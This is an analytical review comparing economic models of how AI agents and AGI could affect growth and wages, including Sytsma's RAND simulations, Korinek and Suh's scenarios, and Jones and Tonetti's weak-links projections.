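Even with a fixed range, the results depend on how the draws are distributed within it, and either of two distributions is defensible if only the limits are known. If every value of $\chi$ between 0.00001 and 0.01 is equally likely, the median draw is about 0.005. If each tenfold interval is equally likely, the median is about 0.0003, so the same hardware runs about a sixteenth as many agents.

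This matters because $\chi$ influences the growth gap more than any other input. Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the gap from the inputs, then scrambled one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling $\chi$ worsened them most, but the share of GDP invested in hardware and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a lot. In a separate check, changing the adjustment to $\phi$ by 0.01 moved the growth gap by nearly 1 point, and by up to 3 points near the ends of the adjustment's range. There is no data on that adjustment, so a slightly wider range would have been just as defensible and could have given much more extreme results.

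In reality, some of the inputs would also move together. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which presents a later model of two rival blocs, draws each input independently, with every value in its range equally likely. Applied to the two worlds, this method makes heavy spending on nearly useless agents as likely as heavy spending on excellent ones. Firms would probably spend more on better agents, which would make both very low and very high growth more common than independent draws imply.

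Wide ranges are still useful for identifying which unknowns matter most. RAND has long run models this way to test strategies against many possible futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) says the purpose is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

Some evidence on $\chi$ is now available, but it narrows the range very little. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates 7 million for late 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware by that of the brain gives only about 100,000 workers. Sytsma's upper limit is close to this brain-based figure, so it may be too low for the tasks that AI can do.

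Costs are also falling much faster than in the model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At 15 percent a year, hardware prices would take almost 16 years to fall that far. The 13-fold rate comes from tests in maths, science and games of skill, and may not apply to whole jobs or last for twenty years.

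### Assumptions shared by every run

RAND's 1,000 runs vary the model's inputs but not its equations, which could be wrong. Every run assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, as in one version of Korinek and Suh's model. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* acknowledges, in discussing *GATE*, that no single model of this kind will capture every potential bottleneck.

Sytsma acknowledges in the 2026 report that this assumption overstates how well current AI can replace people, and works out a version without it. In that version, extra agents add less and less as long as human work remains important. If human and AI work were equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited agents could only double the effective workforce. Output would then at most double once capital had caught up, leaving aside faster research. This limit would rule out the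 extreme runs that pull up the mean, though not necessarily the median result of 1.65 times.

The model is also weak on physical work. Sytsma says that an agent's labour includes the services of robots and sensors, but in the model the number of agents depends only on computing hardware. So an agent that repairs boilers costs no more than one that keeps accounts, and both get cheaper at the same pace. If robots improved more slowly than chips, physical jobs would hold back growth for longer than they do in the model.

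The model also has no delay between installing hardware and getting useful work from it. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) suggests that AI may take time to change the economy, as electricity and the internet did.

Sytsma lists other omissions from the RAND model, including disruption from job losses, competition between countries, and limits on electricity supply. Some runs produce billions of agents, which would need a great many power stations. Sytsma concludes that the simplifications probably exaggerate the benefits of agents, but acknowledges that AI could be far more efficient than the model's ranges allow.

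### The cost of choosing tools

Every run also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want. Sytsma therefore calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth until 2045. With future output discounted by 8 percent a year, it would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives most weight to the runs in which agents add little. Sytsma considers it a low bar, since preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4–7.7 times GDP.

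Sytsma also estimated that reaching take-off a year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP in the median run. The method shifts the whole growth path a year earlier, so it counts ordinary growth as well as growth from agents. By the same calculation, an economy with no agents and 2 percent annual growth would show a gain of about 20 percent of GDP. The remaining 40 percent or so depends on agents.

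## Korinek and Suh's model of the arrival of general AI

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) begins with today's economy and follows it as AI takes over one task after another, whereas Sytsma's Agent World begins with agents that can already replace any worker. Korinek and Suh's definition of AGI includes physical work. In their main example, output grows by 2 percent a year and wages rise with it if there are always some human tasks that AI has yet to learn. If AI learns them all, growth settles at 18 percent a year and wages collapse.

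### Labour that firms can build

Growth could speed up this much because general AI would turn labour into something that firms can accumulate, like capital. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, starts the explanation with farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, where output depended mainly on land and labour. Population grew whenever there was food to spare, so people were plentiful, land was scarce, and most people earned barely enough to live on. In an industrial economy, output depends on capital and labour:

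$$Y=A\,F(K,L)$$

Firms can build more machines ($K$) but not more workers ($L$). Labour became the scarce input, and average pay rose about 20-fold. With AGI and equally capable robots, the formula becomes

$$Y=A\,F(K,\,L+M)$$

where $M$ is the stock of computers and robots that do human work. A firm that needs more labour can now build it. As in Agent World, the economy can then grow through investment alone, even if technology ($A$) does not improve. The machines only have to produce enough to replace the ones that wear out, with something left over to invest.

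### The automation frontier

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of computation a machine needs to do each one. This differs from how hard people find a task; folding laundry, for example, would probably rank far above long division.

In the model, machines can at any moment do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This frontier rises exponentially, as in Moore's Law, regardless of what happens in the economy. The share of tasks below the frontier is $\Phi$. The scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks there are at each level of complexity, which also affects how fast $\Phi$ rises.

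While capital is plentiful, firms use it for everything it can do and keep workers for the rest. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which simplifies their formula for output to

$$Y=\frac{A}{\Phi^2/K+(1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

Workers earn more than machines as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task, or

$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

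When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, keeping all workers on the tasks that machines can't do requires four units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99 percent, it requires 99. If automation advances too fast for the capital stock to keep up, there are more workers than those tasks need, and some return to tasks that machines can also do. A worker then earns no more than the unit of capital that could do the same job, and output becomes $Y=A(K+L)$.

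### The race between automation and investment

Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down unless there is enough capital to make the remaining human work more valuable. The table applies the formula to Korinek and Suh's starting values, in which machines do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. Only automation and capital change, and the starting wage is set to 100.

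| Tasks machines can do | Wage with starting capital | Wage with twice the capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Without new investment, further automation lowers wages from the start. With ten times the capital, wages almost quintuple before they fall, and nearly all of the fall comes as the last tenth of tasks is automated. Past wage growth would therefore be a poor guide to future wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks are even harder to substitute for each other, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

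The final wage is the same in every column because by that point one worker produces as much as one unit of capital, however much capital there is.

### Endless or finite human work

In the "business as usual" scenario, task complexity has no upper limit. Each year machines become able to do 1 percent of the tasks that only people could do until then, so the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Output grows by about 2 percent a year. Korinek and Suh hold $A$ constant, so all of this growth comes from automation.

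Their formulas also give the long-run result for faster automation with the same endless supply of harder tasks:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Output growth per year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | 0% |

Up to 9 percent, investment keeps up and faster automation is good for workers. Beyond that, capital can't grow fast enough, and above 18 percent wages collapse even though there is always some work that only people can do. An endless supply of human tasks is therefore neither enough to protect wages nor enough to prevent growth of 18 percent. (Korinek and Suh write that labour's share of income approaches one when automation runs at between 9 and 18 percent. This looks like a slip, since wages grow more slowly than output there.)

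In their AGI scenarios, the range of complexity has an upper limit, because the human brain can do only so much computation. Trammell and Korinek make a similar argument about new kinds of work. People have invented many jobs over the past century, such as web developer and data scientist, but these jobs all require the same limited set of physical and mental abilities. A machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

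This seems right in principle, but it gives no date. Trammell and Korinek warn that forecasts based on current lists of tasks may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

Society could also choose to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh mention judges, lawmakers and priests, whose work they call "nostalgic jobs". They doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, for example, leaving cases to people might become hard to justify.

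### The four scenarios

| Scenario | What happens to human-only tasks | Long-run growth per year | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never run out | 2% | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | 18% | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | 18% | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but an endless tail remains | about 2% | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

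The share of tasks that only people can do starts at 39 percent and falls by about 2 percentage points a year in the baseline AGI scenario and 8 points a year in the aggressive one. If firms invested only enough to replace worn-out capital, wages would reach their floor when machines could do 82 percent of tasks, after 11 years in the baseline scenario and 2.7 years in the aggressive one. Extra investment delays this, but in the aggressive scenario there is little time for it. In both scenarios wages end up 64 percent below their starting level and stay there while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

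In the bout of automation scenario, AI might quickly take over most office work while law or custom reserves other work for people. Wages collapse because too many workers compete for the work that is left. Investment eventually catches up with automation, labour becomes scarce again, and wages start to rise. The long-run growth rate in the table follows from the assumption that machines learn the remaining tasks as slowly as in the business-as-usual scenario.

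The deadlines of 5 and 20 years come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might take 5 to 20 years but that he had little confidence in this estimate. Korinek adds that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years, which makes the aggressive scenario implausible for the whole economy. But in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, an early version with only the first three scenarios, Korinek (2023) gave each a probability of more than 10 percent.

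Korinek and Suh also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so around year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output that full automation would have allowed. Taxing part of that output and paying it to workers would be far cheaper, though Korinek expects the politics to be difficult.

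### Where the 18 percent comes from

After full automation, the growth rate depends on four numbers:

$$g=\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{0.50-0.04-0.10}{2}=0.18$$

$A$ is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year by itself, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The parameter $\rho$ measures people's impatience, and $\eta$ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consuming less now and more later.

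The often-quoted figure of 18 percent is therefore correct as arithmetic, and Korinek repeated it in his later summary. It is the long-run growth rate, reached after automation has overtaken investment, and it is the same whether AGI takes 5 years or 20. Because the model runs in continuous time, 18 percent compounds to 19.7 percent over a year, and the economy doubles in just under four years.

The figure is very sensitive to the inputs:

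| Change to the model | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Capital produces 0.3 a year instead of 0.5 | 8% |
| Capital wears out at 20% a year instead of 10% | 13% |
| Stronger preference for steady consumption ($\eta=3$) | 12% |
| People save 30% of GDP | 5% |
| People save 25% of GDP | 2.5% |

The last two rows matter because growth of 18 percent requires people to save and invest 56 percent of GDP. Sytsma assumed 20 to 30 percent for Agent World. People might well save more if capital earned 40 percent a year after wear and tear, as it does in this model. Income would also move from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income. But Trammell and Korinek point out that higher interest rates could raise or lower saving, and in some models most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend their wealth.

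The value of $A$ is an even bigger assumption than it looks. Initially, each dollar of capital helps produce 46 cents of output a year, with people doing 39 percent of the tasks. After full automation, the same dollar produces 50 cents with no people at all. The model therefore implies that if AGI arrived tomorrow and everyone stopped working, today's capital stock would produce 8 percent more than it does now.

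Most of today's capital consists of things like houses, roads and lorries, which can't be used to write contracts or care for patients. The main version of Korinek and Suh's model sets this aside and treats capital as a single substance that firms can move to any task as soon as AI learns it. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where firms must first build specialised capital, such as computer chips. Wages then fall only as fast as firms install the chips, and the chips earn unusually high returns until there are enough of them. This delays the effects of automation but does not change the long-run growth rate.

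### A fixed input

Korinek and Suh's main scenarios also assume that firms can make more of every input except people. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, each additional machine has less of it to work with. In another extension, they give a fixed input 10 percent of national income:

$$Y=A\,(K+L)^{0.9}\,T^{0.1}$$

where $T$ is the fixed input and AI can already do every task. Returns to capital now decline as capital accumulates. With technology held constant, growth eventually stops.

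Growth could take a very long time to stop, however. If capital still produced 50 percent of its value a year at the moment of full automation, consumption would then be growing by 18 percent a year. Under the model's saving rule, consumption growth would slow to about 13 percent once the economy had ten times as much capital, 9 percent with a hundred times as much, and 5.5 percent with a thousand times as much. It would reach zero only after capital had grown more than 300,000-fold. Growth could therefore remain very fast for several decades, even though a fixed input of this kind rules out permanent growth of 18 percent.

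The effect on wages is worse. When the business-as-usual scenario includes a fixed input, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Automation continues at its usual pace, but investment slows because extra capital earns less and less. Workers therefore end up badly off even in the scenario that was safest for them, although the supply of human tasks never runs out.

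Trammell and Korinek consider natural resources a weak constraint for the foreseeable future. Resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. In their version, technology also keeps improving. When capital can do all the work, lasting growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed input's share of income. With 1 percent progress and a 5 percent share, growth is 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when labour is the fixed input and receives two thirds of income.

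That calculation assumes the resource share stays at 5 percent. If machines and resources are poor substitutes, the share would rise as machines multiplied, until growth depended on how quickly technology made better use of the resources. Trammell and Korinek think this will probably happen eventually, but only after a long period of acceleration.

### Fast growth from production alone

Korinek and Suh get growth of 18 percent with no new inventions except the AI itself. Trammell and Korinek, who review the wider literature, conclude that this is one of the more robust results. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth rises sharply if machines can replace people closely enough in production, even if human scientists still do all the research. If technology also makes machines better at building machines, growth keeps accelerating. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots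 doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Automating research as well would strengthen the effect, and in one of Korinek and Suh's extensions it makes output approach infinity within a finite time.

Full automation might not require rapid progress in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job exists but costs far more than a worker. If its price stays the same while wages keep rising, firms will eventually find it worth buying. Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth and a falling labour share are likely at some point, whatever current data show about the next few years.

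They are much less confident that wages will fall. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people in every task. If customers see even a small difference between a human carer and a robot, the human carer's work becomes more valuable as robots and output increase. Wages can then rise quickly even as labour's share of income disappears.

Horses are the usual counterexample. Korinek notes that they still have a comparative advantage at some things, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. Trammell and Korinek are less bleak, noting that horses do a much smaller share of tasks than they once did, but total spending on them has never come close to zero. This offers little comfort to an individual worker, because the number of horses could fall in a way that nobody would accept for people.

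### Growth that follows computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result without assuming that AI takes over every task. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature and customer support may be supplementary.

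In this model, AGI can use computing power to do any kind of work. Each task requires a certain amount of computation, and firms decide whether the task is a good use of a limited supply. As computing power grows, firms automate all the bottlenecks, because any left to people would limit the rest of the economy. People may always do some supplementary work, which Fortune (2026) reported may not be important enough to automate.

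If every task is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y=A\,(Q+H)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power and $H$ is the computing power needed to replicate all human work. Supplementary work adds another term, but that term stays limited. Since $H$ hardly changes, output eventually grows at the same rate as $Q$. A worker earns at most the cost of the computation that would replace them, so labour's share of income again falls to zero.

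Restrepo does not forecast a growth rate. He reports that the world's computing capacity rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, which is 29 percent a year. But output would not grow that fast as soon as AGI arrived. Restrepo puts current capacity at $10^{21}$ calculations a second and the human brain at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$. At those values, all the world's computers could replace at most about a million people. If capacity doubled every ten months, as Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, it would take 11 to 19 years to match the brains of eight billion people. Until then, people would account for most of $Q+H$, and output would grow much more slowly than computing power.

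Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power, $Q$, as given and extends it to a possible limit of $10^{54}$ calculations a second. Korinek and Suh at least derive the growth of capital from what people save.

*GATE*, the Epoch AI model whose default settings produce growth of 30 percent a year, fills in some of these gaps. Investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. The speed of automation therefore depends on how much the economy spends on it, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model the frontier moves at a preset pace. *GATE* also assumes that research gets harder over time and that adjustment costs make it expensive to expand investment very quickly. Korinek and Suh had listed adjustment costs and innovation as next steps for their model.

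These additions make the path to full automation more realistic, but they require more numbers that nobody has measured, such as the computing power needed to automate the last tasks. Trammell and Korinek describe the calibration of models like *GATE* as partly speculative. Users can change the settings in an online version, which is probably more useful than quoting the model's default result.

### What today's data leave open

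Better data on the current economy would not settle the question, as Trammell and Korinek explain using the example of wages. Economists can observe how much capital and labour each contribute to output today, but not how much of that contribution comes from the share of tasks the input performs and how much from its productivity at each task. Different combinations of the two fit the same data but imply different wages after full automation.

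The same argument applies to growth. The table shows Korinek and Suh's model with different starting shares of tasks done by machines, and with the productivity of machines and people adjusted to keep current output, wages and returns to capital unchanged.

| Tasks machines do today | Output per unit of capital after full automation | Long-run growth per year | Change in wages after full automation |
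|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.66 | 26% | −79% |
| 61% (Korinek and Suh) | 0.50 | 18% | −64% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 10% | −42% |
| 43% | 0.25 | 5.5% | −25% |

Today's economy looks the same in all four rows. The rows differ in how productive machines would be at the tasks that people still do, which cannot be measured in any existing economy because machines are not doing those tasks yet. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before it, and data from national accounts can't rule that out either.

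Economists will learn more as AI takes over particular jobs and they can see how much capital it takes to replace a worker. But the early evidence may mislead them, because firms automate first where machines are cheapest relative to people. The tasks that determine whether growth ends up closer to 5 percent or 25 percent will probably be among the last to be automated.

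## Jones and Tonetti's model, in which human tasks slow the acceleration

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people run out of tasks after 5 or 20 years, figures based on Geoffrey Hinton's guess at how long AGI might take. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950 and project the process forward. In their January 2026 draft, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output per person is only 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. Growth may still explode eventually, but until then the tasks that only people can do hold it back.

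### Output when every task is necessary

The idea of weak links comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. Conversable Economist explains that the name refers to the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

In its simplest version, Jones and Tonetti's model combines tasks with the formula that Korinek and colleagues use, without the weights and with $\sigma$ below one. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

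$$\frac{1}{Y}=\frac{1}{Y_1}+\frac{1}{Y_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{Y_n}$$

Suppose 100 workers do ten equally important tasks, with ten workers on each, and each worker produces one unit. The right-hand side is ten tenths, so output is 1. Now AI does five of the tasks for free and without limit. Those five drop out of the sum, which leaves five tenths, and output doubles to 2. If the 50 displaced workers all move to the other five tasks, each of those has 20 workers. The sum is then five twentieths, so output is 4, four times the original level. Further improvements in AI on its five tasks can't raise output any more, because it already does them without limit.

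For the case where workers stay where they are, Jones and Tonetti derive a simple rule. If AI makes tasks free that account for a share $s$ of all costs, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table applies the rule to different shares. The second row is their estimate for all cognitive labour, which they assume is one third of GDP, half of labour's two-thirds share.

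| What AI makes free | Share of costs | GDP if $\sigma=0.3$ | GDP if $\sigma=0.5$ | GDP if $\sigma=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

An infinite improvement in cognitive labour would raise output by only 50 percent, but if that gain came within ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

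The rule also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and the capital stock stayed the same, GDP would double with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and rise by 48 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.3, compared with 19 percent if they did nothing. Many office workers would be bad at jobs such as electrical work, so the actual gain would probably fall between the gains with full reallocation and with none.

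Weak links can also explain why some jobs survive automation. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job other than reading scans. He expects wages to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, such as driving for Uber.

### Evidence on the elasticity between tasks

Nobody has measured $\sigma$ directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, Young found about 0.4 to 0.5, and Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many studies, argue for an average of 0.3.

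These figures should be upper limits for $\sigma$. When machines get cheaper, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform, and they also give machines new tasks. The estimates include both responses, but $\sigma$ covers only the first. The argument is weaker for estimates from short periods, because firms have little time to automate anything new.

Computers provide some separate evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti show that the share of business income going to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. Instead, the share fell, even though computers were also taking on new tasks. The data come from a 2024 release, so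 they miss much of the boom in AI data centres.

All this supports a value of $\sigma$ below one but doesn't show how far below. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and a July critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), quotes 0.2. At these values, free cognitive labour would raise GDP by 50, 19 and 11 percent respectively. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's published article in which replacing half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which is the result the rule gives when $\sigma$ is 0.2.

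### Automation and growth since 1950

The historical part of the study covers US private business as a whole and five industries. Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

$$g_{\text{TFP}}=b+s_K\,(g_{\text{machines}}-g_{\text{people}})$$

Here $g_{\text{machines}}$ is how fast machines get better at the tasks they do, $g_{\text{people}}$ is how fast people get better at theirs, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The term $b$ covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better products.

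Official statistics include TFP growth and the capital share, but not $b$. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start with labour productivity, which grew by 2.4 percent a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Part of that growth came from automation, because the same workers could concentrate on fewer tasks. They estimate that 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks were automated each year. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, that alone would have raised labour productivity by $1.7/(1-0.5)=3.4$ points a year. This is 1 point more than the actual increase, so $b$ was about minus 1 percent a year. Since TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved about 6 points a year faster than people.

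This calculation assumes that firms next automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. In support, Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If firms had automated the tasks that used the least labour, machines' lead could have been smaller than the calculation implies.

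The table gives the results from both drafts. The last two columns show the share of TFP growth that would have disappeared if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950 (or after 1987, for the four industries whose data start then).

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead, January draft | Machines' lead, March draft | Growth lost, January draft | Growth lost, March draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
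| Private business | 1.2% | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | 134% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 4.9 points | 3.2 points | 39% | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 14.1 points | 9.5 points | 30% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 7.2 points | 5.5 points | 74% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 12.1 points | 8.5 points | 73% | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 7.3 points | 3.8 points | 95% | 50% |

Jones and Tonetti summarised machines' lead as at least 5 percentage points a year in January and at least 3 in March. All the figures for the lead and for lost growth are lower bounds.

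The losses are so large because machines would have kept improving at a fixed set of tasks. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 percent in 2023. Further improvements in machines would then have barely affected total output. A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as fast without new tasks, although they accept that research would probably have gone elsewhere.

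Automation's share of growth therefore depends on whether one counts the improvements in machines after they take over a task. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts that share at around half.

### A feedback loop that starts slowly

For the projection, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already shown in theory that such a loop could lead to explosive growth. In the model, ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

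The strength of the loop comes down to one number, $\Phi$. If output rises by 1 percent, research spending also rises by 1 percent, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output by a further $\Phi$ percent. When $\Phi$ is above one, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. In a simplified version of the model, the time until output becomes infinite is

$$t=\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

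where $g$ is the initial growth rate. In the January draft, $\Phi$ is 1.4 and growth starts at 1.4 percent, so the explosion takes 178 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount. The result means that growth rates rise without limit until something outside the model stops them.

In the March draft, $\Phi$ is 0.95, and growth eventually settles at

$$\frac{0.95\times 1\%}{1-0.95}=19\%$$

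a year, where the 1 percent is population growth. If $\Phi$ were 0.90, the result would be 9 percent. If it were 0.97, it would be 32 percent. The data since 1950 cannot determine $\Phi$ that precisely, so they say very little about growth in the distant future.

The near-term projections have changed much less. The table shows how far output per person rises above its trend if automation continues as it has since 1950.

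| Version | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 38% |

A gain of 4 percent over twenty years is 0.2 percentage points a year. The trend already assumes that machines, now including AI, keep taking over tasks, so this figure, unlike Acemoglu's estimate, can't be read as AI's contribution to growth.

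Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which AI raises research productivity by a one-time 25 percent beyond what past automation would imply, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. Output in 2040 is then 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent, which is about one extra percentage point of growth a year. The slow result for 2040 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AI does no more for research than earlier technologies did.

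### Three endings that look alike for 75 years

The history of automation doesn't show whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti ran the model with three different endings:

| | Tasks left for people in the end | Capital's share of income | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None | Rises to 100% | Rises without limit |
| Incomplete automation | 3% | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
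| Baseline | A share that shrinks but never reaches zero | Stays near 37% | Rises without limit (January) or settles at about 19% a year (March) |

With incomplete automation, the few tasks that people still do eventually limit output, and growth slows to the pace at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these could include running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Capital's share of income falls to zero because machines do their tasks for almost nothing, so workers receive nearly all the income, the opposite of what happens in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

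The three paths are almost the same for the next 75 years. People who think AI will one day do everything should therefore make the same forecast for 2060 as people who think some work will always need humans, if they agree on the pace of automation. No growth data from this century could show which ending is right, because even a perfect match between the model and the next fifty years of GDP would support infinite income and near-stagnation equally.

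Economists would struggle even to confirm that growth was accelerating, because an extra 0.2 points a year is far smaller than the normal year-to-year swings in growth. They could learn more from the model's inputs, by checking how fast machines are taking over human tasks and whether spending on a task falls when AI makes it cheap.

Balsinde reports that the delay could give people time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI. Jones is less reassuring about the risks, because damaging a single link can break a chain. Someone could use AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the large economic gains arrived.

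### The numbers that came from ChatGPT

The accounting requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business, the estimates averaged 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Korinek and Suh assume that machines do 61 percent of tasks today.

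Jones and Tonetti label their January draft very preliminary and warn that the ChatGPT estimates are the weakest part of their results. The March draft is still preliminary and uses the same automation rates, though they plan to repeat the exercise many times to find the margin of error. The instructions they printed are rough in places. For example, in those for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

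An error in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate could change the historical findings a lot. If the true rate were half the estimate, the January draft's lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people in private business would fall from 6.2 percentage points a year to 1.2. At least 45 percent of TFP growth after 1950 would still have depended on automation. In the March draft, the lower bound on machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the accounting would no longer be evidence of that.

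One reason the 81 percent figure may be too high is that Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that already existed in 1950. They treat later inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so tilling soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor counts as the same task. This keeps the model simple, since adding another necessary task could reduce output. But if people today spend much of their time on work that did not exist in 1950, machines do less than 81 percent of the total.

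### If AI is unlike past automation

A more basic objection is that the past may be a poor guide to general AI. Engineers have had to automate farming and driving separately because a combine harvester cannot learn to drive a taxi, but general AI could learn both jobs.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model and suggests several changes. New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. And AI might make ideas easier to find, in which case estimates from the past would no longer apply. Coey has not built a model with these features, so it is unclear how much faster growth would be.

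Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that this change is too recent to affect data ending between 2017 and 2023. The post predicts robots that can do general human labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Human labour would then no longer be a weak link, though others, such as energy, would remain. On this view, nearly the whole disagreement with Jones is about when such robots will arrive. The 2030 forecast also relies on extrapolation, mostly from AI's progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones.

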